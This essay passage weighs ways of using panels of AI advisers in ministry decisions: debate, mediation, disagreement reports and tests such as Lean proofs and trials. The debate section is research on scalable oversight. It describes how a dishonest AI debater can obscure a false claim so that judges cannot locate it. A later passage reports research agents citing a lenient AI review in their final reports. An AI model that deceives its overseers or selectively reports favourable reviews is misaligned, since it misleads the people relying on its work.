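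Google's later work has moved towards experiment. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor and used it to design a safer route to MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. The product shared key structural features with the intended material. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. So Co-Scientist's developers use argument to choose what to test, and a ministry that can't run the test would be relying on the tournament alone.

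### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that helps people deliberate on policy questions by mediating their disagreements. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system for drafting group statements, mostly with groups of about five people in Britain. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements, and a second, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election, under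 a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to draft revised statements for another vote.

In 75 groups, another participant acted as the mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the system would beat a skilled negotiator.

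The effect on people's own views matters more for the case for argument. Groups were less evenly split after mediation. The gap between the share of members on one side of an issue and the share on the other widened by about eight percentage points, but it did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may matter more than the AI. Minorities held 29% of the opinions on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms, so the system did not simply side with the majority.

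But agreement does not make a statement accurate. The system does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. The ministry could reasonably use it to help patients and taxpayers agree on how bad a failed measure would be compared with the benefit of a successful one, which determines the threshold of 0.65, but it would be a poor way to estimate the probability that the measure works.

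The team has since considered much larger groups in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They fear that a statement acceptable to 1,000 people might have very little content, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected their views. They suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each, and merging the statements in stages that participants can inspect. Another worry is that the system may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so the simulated election would represent them badly.

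Other critics dispute the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe objects that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which participants, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI facilitated, although the study did not test any AI output.

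*Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with a fast mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back. This saves them time, but when a representative changes its position, they have to trust that it did so for reasons they would accept.

### Why a false step may be easier to expose than to defend

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems take turns arguing for opposite answers, rather than trying to agree, with the one that persuades a judge earning the reward. They meant this mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a debate.

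If the adviser at 0.9 offers an argument with forty necessary steps, its opponent only has to show that one of them fails. The opponent might point out that the estimate assumes 80% of patients will use the measure. If the first adviser cites a survey in support, the opponent might reply that it covered only people who had already enrolled. An official who could never have assessed the whole argument can check whom the survey covered. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a dispute over a large piece of software narrows to which version of a library is in use.

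When two systems disagree about the result of a calculation, they can narrow the dispute to a single step. In a calculation of a million steps, for example, one system states its intermediate result at the halfway point. If the other accepts it, the disputed error must be in the second half. Otherwise it is in the first. They divide that half in the same way, and after twenty divisions the judge has only one step to check, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

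Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a more general version. A judge is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. An efficient judge can check "yes" answers to problems in a class called NP if a single adviser supplies a written proof. With two opposed debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with similarly limited memory but unlimited time. Theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

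In a board game of limited length, for example, a written proof that White can force a win may have to cover every possible reply by Black, and could be far too long to read. In a debate, one system plays White's best moves, the other plays Black's best replies, and the judge only has to see how that one game ends.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the small question at the end. Only experiments with human judges can show whether training will produce such debaters and whether officials will judge so reliably. Unlike a calculation or a game, the ministry's question may also depend on a trial that nobody has run, and no debate can supply its result. Refuting the argument for 0.9 also doesn't show that 0.2 is right, since both estimates may rest on bad arguments.

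### Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator reply

Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so hard to check that neither side can find the false one. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in trials of debate.

The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method quickly finds its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of the ten claims is false but can only guess which, so nine times in ten it attacks a true claim and loses. If it guesses correctly, its opponent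 divides that range into ten more.

A policy argument can have the same structure without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the adviser at 0.9 relies on a simulation with 300 assumptions, each plausible on its own. A sceptic who knows that similar measures have usually failed may be fairly sure the result is too optimistic but unable to say which assumption is wrong. The sceptic then loses the debate if the judge insists on a specific error.

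An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. That loses much of the benefit of debate, which is that the judge needs to examine only a small part of the argument.

Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task instead. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges only the last round. If the label is correct, the prover's reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

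In the example of the primes, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't locate the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the tactic one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The estimator can therefore express justified doubt without finding the flaw.

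Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win if it can answer the subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε* whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with twenty steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 20, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 20% chance of error in the conclusion.

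The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This sounds sensible when the argument is for adopting a risky measure, but the protocol would also reject a correct warning against the measure if the warning depended on a delicate chain of reasoning.

The computation required may be a further obstacle. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten. The theory is also still changing. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

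With current models, criticism without rebuttals may capture most of the benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues had strong models propose and criticise solutions to coding and logic problems while weaker models judged whether the solutions were correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with a critic than when the proposer argued alone, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This result fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that much of the benefit comes from later rounds, as the dispute narrows to something the judge can check. However, the judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, and narrowing may matter more when an argument is too long for any judge to read.

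## The case for showing decision-makers the disagreement

Aggregation and argument both usually leave the minister with a single answer. Some people would instead show her all five estimates and the reasons behind them, because they think a single answer leaves out something she needs.

They argue in part that a ministry can use disagreement to decide what to do next. Suppose two ministries each have a panel with a mean of 0.62. In one, all five advisers answered 0.62 because similar measures have worked 62% of the time. In the other, the answers were 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the adviser at 0.2 relied on a foreign trial that the others thought irrelevant. Going by the average, neither ministry should adopt the measure, but the second can do better by finding out whether the trial is relevant.

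Suppose the officials think each adviser is equally likely to be right. Then there is an 80% chance that the trial is irrelevant, in which case the measure's probability of success is 0.725, the mean of the other four estimates. If a successful measure is worth 1, the threshold of 0.65 implies that a failed one loses 1.86, so adoption at 0.725 is worth 0.725 − 0.275 × 1.86, or 0.21. If the trial is relevant, the ministry does nothing and loses nothing. Finding out whether it is relevant is therefore worth roughly 0.8 × 0.21, or about 17% of the benefit of a successful measure. That is probably far more than it costs to have someone read the trial report. The first ministry has no comparable question to investigate.

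The other reason to show the disagreement concerns values. The minister has to be the one to decide whether a failure is nearly twice as bad as a success is good, because parliament and voters can hold her, but not an AI adviser, to account for that judgement. If the advisers argue until they agree on a recommendation, they may settle the question without anyone noticing.

Merging the advisers' answers into one can hide both the evidence worth checking and the value judgement involved, much as Britain's combined range for R hid the conflict between case data and hospital data.

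### Multiple advocacy

The best-known plan for organising disagreement among advisers comes from foreign policy. Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, examined American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation, and concluded that presidents should manage and use the conflicts among their advisers. Under multiple advocacy, the executive must ensure that somebody argues for each option of interest. It must also compensate for unequal resources among the advocates, so that a large department doesn't win just because it has more analysts. The advocates also need time to argue, which a crisis may not allow.

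George gives the job of running this process to the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, whom he calls the "custodian-manager". The custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policy in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. A custodian who wants a particular outcome has a reason to give its opponents less time.

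The custodian also watches for malfunctions, and George identifies nine. In one, the advisers settle their differences in private and present the president with a unanimous recommendation. In another, the president depends on a single channel of information. In a third, only the supporters of an option examine its main assumptions. A panel of AI advisers can have all of these faults. Machine deliberation settles differences in private by design if the ministry sees only the final answers. Advisers that search the same short list of websites are close to a single channel of information.

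AI advisers make some of the conditions easier to meet. The ministry can give all five the same documents and computing time, and they can exchange arguments in minutes. Getting a wide range of options is harder. A cabinet department has its own responsibilities to defend, so it will often speak up for an option that others would ignore. AI advisers have no such responsibilities, so all five may favour national adoption. The ministry would then have to ask for the case for other options.

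One standard objection, made by Destler (1972) in *Comment*, is that the plan defines the custodian's role carefully but pays little attention to how the custodian would get enough leverage to perform it. A junior official who runs a panel of AI advisers has the same problem if the minister's office wants to leave out an unwelcome answer. Other standard objections are that the process takes up a leader's time, that advocates tend to exaggerate, and that news of a split can leak. Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, studied the Carter administration, whose national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, both managed the process and forcefully advocated his own policies.

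One objection to showing decision-makers the disagreement is weaker when the advisers are AI systems. Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, who had worked for President Kennedy, as saying that a president who chooses between pieces of advice also chooses between the people who gave them. Such a president will hesitate to overrule a cabinet officer whose prestige is at stake. A minister can overrule an AI adviser without humiliating a colleague, though the officials who bought the system may be embarrassed.

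### The Team B exercise

Organised disagreement can also mislead. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let three groups of outside experts, known as Team B, study the agency's evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write rival assessments. Two groups covered air defence and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet aims and caused most of the controversy. It argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that CIA analysts were wrong to assume those leaders thought as Americans did.

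Critics hold that the Team B exercise exaggerated the Soviet threat and helped to discredit arms control. Anne Hessing Cahn makes this case at length in *Killing Detente* (1998). Team B projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that one might exist.

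Pipes defended the exercise in *Commentary* in 1986. He argued that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up for years, and that it took outsiders to make the agency examine its assumptions about Soviet thinking. The purpose was to hear the strongest case for a different view, which a balanced paper would not have provided.

The critics have the stronger argument about the forecasts. But the two sides largely agree that Pipes's group was one-sided, and in this respect the exercise fell short of multiple advocacy. The only rival view on Soviet aims was more alarming than the agency's own, and no group argued that the agency already overestimated the threat. A Senate committee that reviewed the episode in 1978 also criticised the group's narrow range of opinion.

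A ministry could easily repeat this mistake. If officials tell one AI adviser to argue that the measure will fail, it will produce a fluent case whether the measure is good or bad. That case can be useful, but a 0.2 from an adviser told to argue against the measure is not an estimate, and readers need to know about the instruction.

### The honest broker

Multiple advocacy relies on advocates to put forward the options. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes an expert who sets out the available options and what each would probably do, without arguing for any of them. This honest broker tries to widen the choice, or at least to make it clear, whereas what Pielke calls an issue advocate tries to narrow it to one option. If a visitor asked where to eat, an issue advocate would name one restaurant, while an honest broker would describe the restaurants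 in town and let the visitor choose.

Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of politics. He objects to experts who claim to report only the science while using it to steer people towards the experts' own preferred option. He thinks honest brokers are most useful when people disagree about values and the facts are uncertain. They are less useful when a tornado is coming, because everybody wants to survive and mainly needs to know where it is.

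The ministry has asked its advisers a yes-or-no question, and they could debate it indefinitely without mentioning a third option. An honest broker might point out that the ministry could try the measure in two regions, offer it only where patients are likely to use it, or wait for the results of a trial. Officials can get some of this benefit by asking each AI adviser for other options before asking for probabilities.

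No list of options is neutral, since whoever draws it up has to leave things out. Pielke recognises this, and thinks a committee with varied views can usually do this better than one person. That is a reason to ask several AI advisers, provided nobody drops the unusual suggestions when combining their lists.

### The Canadian consultation

A recent case from Canada shows how disagreement can disappear from a summary. In October 2025 the innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public and a task force of 28 experts what a new national AI strategy should contain. More than 11,300 respondents gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, and the experts submitted 32 reports.

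ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers and the experts' reports into themes, and that human reviewers checked and refined the results. Officials paraphrased some of the output in the published summary and copied some of it directly. The models helped turn many conflicting opinions into a few pages for decision-makers, though as readers rather than policy advisers.

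In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, accused the government of softening what the experts had said. He put all 32 expert reports into ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. He found the sharpest disagreement on trust and safety, where some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The official summary presented trust as a settled objective, and its conclusion referred to "general consensus" on what public trust requires.

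A reporter at the technology news site BetaKit read all 348 pages for *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* and found that the experts agreed on the problems but proposed widely different remedies. Daniel Debow, of the advocacy group Build Canada, wanted "clear and lightweight" rules and no revival of the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted an independent regulator and "red lines" for the riskiest uses. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser, also thought some of the experts had different theories of how Canada should position itself.

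Geist slightly overstates his case when he says the summary does not engage with government purchasing. ISED does report calls for the government to act as an early customer and to modernise its purchasing. But it leaves out some experts' argument that grants do harm by protecting firms from the market. It presents grants and purchasing as compatible, although several experts wanted one in place of the other.

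The summary of the public's answers is weak in a different way because it contains almost no numbers on opinion. ISED acknowledges that people were divided between optimism and scepticism but doesn't say how many were on each side. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports a keyword count in which 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. The count is crude, because someone who writes "privacy" may be dismissing the worry, but it gives readers some idea of the balance.

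Small minorities were especially easy to lose. ISED reports that its software put answers into the right category at least 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, about 6,500 answers would be in the wrong category, while an opinion that appeared in 3% of the answers would account for only about 1,900. The ministry took outside advice on how to find "meaningful minority opinions" but did not report which ones it found.

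Geist's comparison can't show whether the software or the officials softened the summary, because both had worked on the text he compared with his chatbots' output. He also asked specifically about disagreement, which makes a chatbot more likely to report some, whereas ISED's software sorted text into themes. BetaKit notes that the ministry did not disclose its prompts or how it measured success. A fair test would compare the software's raw output with the published summary, then rerun the same models with a request for disagreements.

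Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, sensibly points out that people put their own spin on summaries all the time. She worries that a technical account of the software's method can make the result look more objective than it is. The summary fed into a real decision. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), describes the strategy that followed as built on extensive national consultations.

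### What a disagreement report contains

When advisers disagree, a useful report gives the minister each answer, the premise they disagree about, and the evidence that would change each answer. For the health measure, officials could ask every adviser to split its estimate into two probabilities: that enough patients will take part, and that the measure will work if they do. If the measure can't work without enough patients, the overall estimate is the product of the two.

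| Estimate | Enough take part | Works if they do | Main source | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Patient survey | Falls to 0.60 if the survey covered only people already enrolled |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.85 | Review of similar measures | Falls to 0.50 if those measures paid patients |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 | The same review | Falls to 0.50 if those measures paid patients |
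| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | Clinic records | Rises to 0.70 if reminders improve attendance |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | Foreign trial | Rises to 0.64 if the trial charged patients a fee |

The advisers nearly agree that the measure works when patients use it, but they disagree about whether patients will. If the adviser at 0.2 used a participation figure of 0.82, its estimate would rise to 0.66, above the threshold. The minister now has a narrower question, which her own officials may know more about than any of the AI advisers. She can also see that the two estimates of 0.7 rest on the same review, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

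Officials can check two of the entries in the last column in an afternoon. Suppose they confirm that the survey covered only enrolled patients and that the foreign trial charged a fee, which the ministry does not plan to do. The estimates become 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.64. The gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, and the mean is 0.648, almost exactly at the threshold. The remaining disagreement is mostly about values. The minister should adopt the measure if she thinks a failure is only one and a half times as bad as a success is good, which puts her threshold at 0.6, but not if she thinks it is twice as bad.

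A language model may be wrong about what would change its answer, so officials should give it the new fact and ask again. They should also mark any adviser that was told to take a side. The official who compiles the report should not recommend a decision, for the same reason that George's custodian should not. If a model drafts the report, as the judge model does in Microsoft's Council, the minister should also receive the original answers, because a summary can make disagreements hard to find even when they are easy to find in the originals, as happened with the Canadian experts' reports.

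A table can also create false balance, because a poorly supported answer takes up as much space as a well-supported one. The column of sources helps, and adding the advisers' track records would help more. Even so, a minister with ten minutes to read it may trust the panel less or pick the answer she likes.

### Adviser shopping

The most serious objection to showing a leader the disagreement is that she may go adviser shopping, which means picking the answer she likes and citing it in public. When there are several AI advisers, one will often agree with her.

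Suppose each adviser recommends a good measure 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, independently of the others. A member of parliament thinks a minister's proposed measure is equally likely to be good or bad. If the minister consulted one adviser and it recommended the measure, the member should raise the probability that the measure is good to 70%. But if the minister consulted five and was ready to cite any that agreed, she would find support 99.8% of the time for a good measure and, as in the earlier example, 83% of the time for a bad one. Citing one adviser's support should then raise the member's probability only to about 55%. If the member learns that the other four advised against the measure, that probability should fall to 7%.

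A leader can also shop for advice earlier, by choosing whom to consult. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) analyse a leader who wants an accurate answer and can consult one or both of two advisers. One shares most of her aims but knows less than the other, who would like a different outcome. She can't verify what either tells her.

In this model, consulting a second adviser can lead the better-informed one to lie. Suppose the right policy is a number between 0 and 1, and the better-informed adviser wants the leader to choose a number 0.11 higher than the evidence supports. If she has one piece of evidence of her own and consults only him, a false report moves her choice by 0.25, which is 0.14 more than he wants. The truth leaves her choice only 0.11 below what he wants, so he tells the truth. If she also consults the loyal adviser, whose evidence is almost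 as good, each report moves her choice by only about 0.2. A false report then overshoots by about 0.09, less than the 0.11 shortfall from telling the truth, so he prefers to lie.

The leader may therefore do best to drop the loyal adviser and keep the better-informed one who disagrees with her. If that adviser's bias grows further, she should go back to the loyal one. So a leader who consults few people, or leaves out a critic, isn't necessarily shopping for advice she likes.

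This excuse is weaker for a panel of AI advisers. The result depends on advisers adjusting their answers to who else is advising, which an AI adviser can't do if it answers alone and isn't told about the others. Adding another adviser also costs very little, so a minister who leaves one out should have some other reason, such as a poor record on similar questions. The model also assumes that the leader wants the truth, whereas a leader who shops for advice wants support.

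Supporters of disclosure reply that a minister can already shop for advice without a disagreement report, by trying several chatbots and mentioning only the one that agreed with her. A report makes this harder if the ministry fixes the panel and the question beforehand, publishes every answer with the decision, and has the minister state which premise she accepts. If she relies on the 0.9, she has to defend a 95% chance that enough patients will take part, and a journalist can ask who answered the survey.

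The Canadian case supports this reply. Geist could publish his criticism in the same week as the official summary because ISED had released the experts' reports, and Scassa argues that such prompt publication should become standard. Publication would do little good without a duty to keep the answers a minister chose not to cite. Disclosure also restrains a minister less than a fixed rule does, because she can still choose the answer she wanted if she is willing to defend it. Disclosure works best on decisions important enough for a parliament or the press to read the report.

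## The case for testing the advice instead of counting advisers

The ministry's panel disagrees mostly about what share of patients would take part in the measure. One adviser expects 25% and another 82%. Officials could ask ten more advisers, which would give them fifteen opinions, or they could offer the measure to twenty patients chosen at random and count how many accept. If the true share is 25%, the chance that more than half accept is about 0.4%. If it is 82%, the chance that half or fewer accept is about 0.1%. Twenty invitations would therefore be enough to tell which of the two advisers is closer, provided the invitations offer patients what the real measure would.

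People who favour testing conclude that one good outside check is more useful than ten opinions. They want the ministry to focus on running tests and finding the most reliable adviser, since the best single model can sometimes match a whole panel. They still think disagreement helps officials decide what to test, at least if officials record the advisers' answers before the advisers see one another's.

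The main ways to check advice, roughly from strongest to weakest, are formal proof, running code, replication, laboratory experiment, policy trial and a record of resolved forecasts. Stronger checks leave less room for error, but a ministry can generally use them less often.

### Formal proof and the OpenAI manuscripts

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language, such as Lean, that is exact enough for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

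On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. The computing effort averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 families of related results, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

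OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total.

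A second AI opinion is a poor substitute for a test. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* reports that when asked about the release, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The model may be right, but a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell, and a third model's opinion would not help much. A Lean proof would settle whether the result is true.

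The release is weak evidence of the model's reliability. If each family answers one of the problems posed, the model produced something publishable on about 9% of them, and OpenAI decided what counted. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Anyone deciding whether to trust the model's next unchecked proof would need to know how often it writes a convincing proof that is wrong, which can't be worked out from the number of successes.

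Even a formal proof can miss errors, because somebody has to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

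Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function. The nearest Lean theorem requires five, so it proves something weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. An official who relies on a formally checked result can therefore trust the formal statement, but not necessarily the accompanying explanation.

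A valid proof may also have been published before. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but the model had only found existing papers that the person who maintains the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

Formalising a proof can be a huge job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the standard library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. Outsiders also can't check a proof that hasn't been released. OpenAI announced in late October that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the foundations of particle physics, but it left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists who want to be convinced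 before they release it.

The ministry will rarely be able to use this kind of check. It could ask for a formal proof that its scheduling software never books two patients into one slot, but no proof can show that patients will turn up.

### Running code and repeating studies

Officials can at least run an adviser's calculation. If an adviser multiplied the chances of success at four steps, a few lines of code can confirm the product. But this check would not detect a mistake in treating the steps as independent. If success in one step makes success in the next more likely, the estimate is too low. Software tests have the same weakness. They cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and a program can pass them all and still solve the wrong problem.

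Replication goes further, because another team repeats a study, ideally with new data. That can expose a lucky result, a coding error or a fabricated dataset. It won't expose a design flaw if the second team copies the design.

An experiment on AI research shows how much can remain wrong after the code runs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the findings. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access to answer each question and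 write a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and written a script to reproduce every result. Their starting ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests and then generalised from the failures. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

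The agents could also consult several AI reviewers, which disagreed. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, while the most lenient external reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that favourable review too much weight and cited it in their final reports, which is adviser shopping. The AI reviewers had raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them alongside minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the AI reviewers can recognise good work, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

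Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They released the reviews and the available logs so that others can judge. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different software setup failed in much the same way. These agents seem to have been unable to do this kind of research in the summer of 2026, but it is unclear whether newer models can.

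The authors' verdict was also an opinion, but it rested on months of work on the same question. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Experiments and policy trials

A laboratory experiment can contradict every adviser. But its results may not hold where the decision takes effect, and this limitation applies to the laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs.

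The ministry could run a policy trial by introducing the measure in some randomly chosen clinics and comparing them with the rest. Suppose such a trial succeeds 80% of the time if the measure would work nationally and 20% of the time if it would not. Starting from the panel's mean estimate of 0.62, a successful trial raises the probability that the measure would work to 0.87, well above the ministry's threshold of 0.65, and a failed trial lowers it to 0.29, well below the threshold. Given the benefits and losses used to set that threshold, running the trial first is worth about 35% of the benefit of a successful measure, before subtracting the cost of the trial and any losses from the delay.

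Trials can mislead too. Clinics in a pilot often get extra staff and attention, which a national programme can't afford. A six-month trial will miss a harm that takes two years to appear. Officials can also pick the trial that gives the answer they want, as easily as they can pick an adviser. If a measure doesn't work and each pilot has a 20% chance of seeming to succeed, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three independent pilots will seem to succeed. The ministry should therefore announce its pilots in advance and publish all the results.

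### What a forecasting record can show

Unlike the other checks, a forecasting record tests the adviser instead of a claim. It is the weakest check on any single answer, because a reliable adviser can still be wrong, but it is often the only one available before the decision.

The usual measure is the Brier score. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the adviser's score is the average squared difference between its forecast probabilities and the outcomes over all questions. Lower is better. A perfect adviser scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

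If the ministry's measure works, the adviser at 0.9 scores 0.01 on that question and the adviser at 0.2 scores 0.64. If it fails, they score 0.81 and 0.04. Exaggeration worsens an adviser's average score in the long run. On questions where the true probability is 0.7, the expected average score is 0.21 for an adviser that answers 0.7 and 0.25 for one that answers 0.9.

Unfortunately, luck on individual questions is large compared with the differences between good advisers. Suppose two advisers' true average scores differ by 0.02. That is what it would cost an adviser to miss the exact probability by 14 percentage points on every question, so the gap matters. Suppose also that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, an assumed figure. The number of resolved questions needed to detect the gap is

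*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. A ministry whose advisers make ten forecasts a month that later resolve would need more than three and a half years to collect enough of them. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and forty forecasts about the same epidemic contain much less information than forty about unrelated subjects.

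The ministry doesn't need that much certainty just to pick an adviser. After 50 questions, the better of the two would have the better average about 83% of the time, and picking the wrong one would worsen the average score by only 0.02. But 50 questions would be far too few to justify telling a parliament that one product is more accurate than another. If the average scores differed by 0.05 instead, about 70 questions would be enough.

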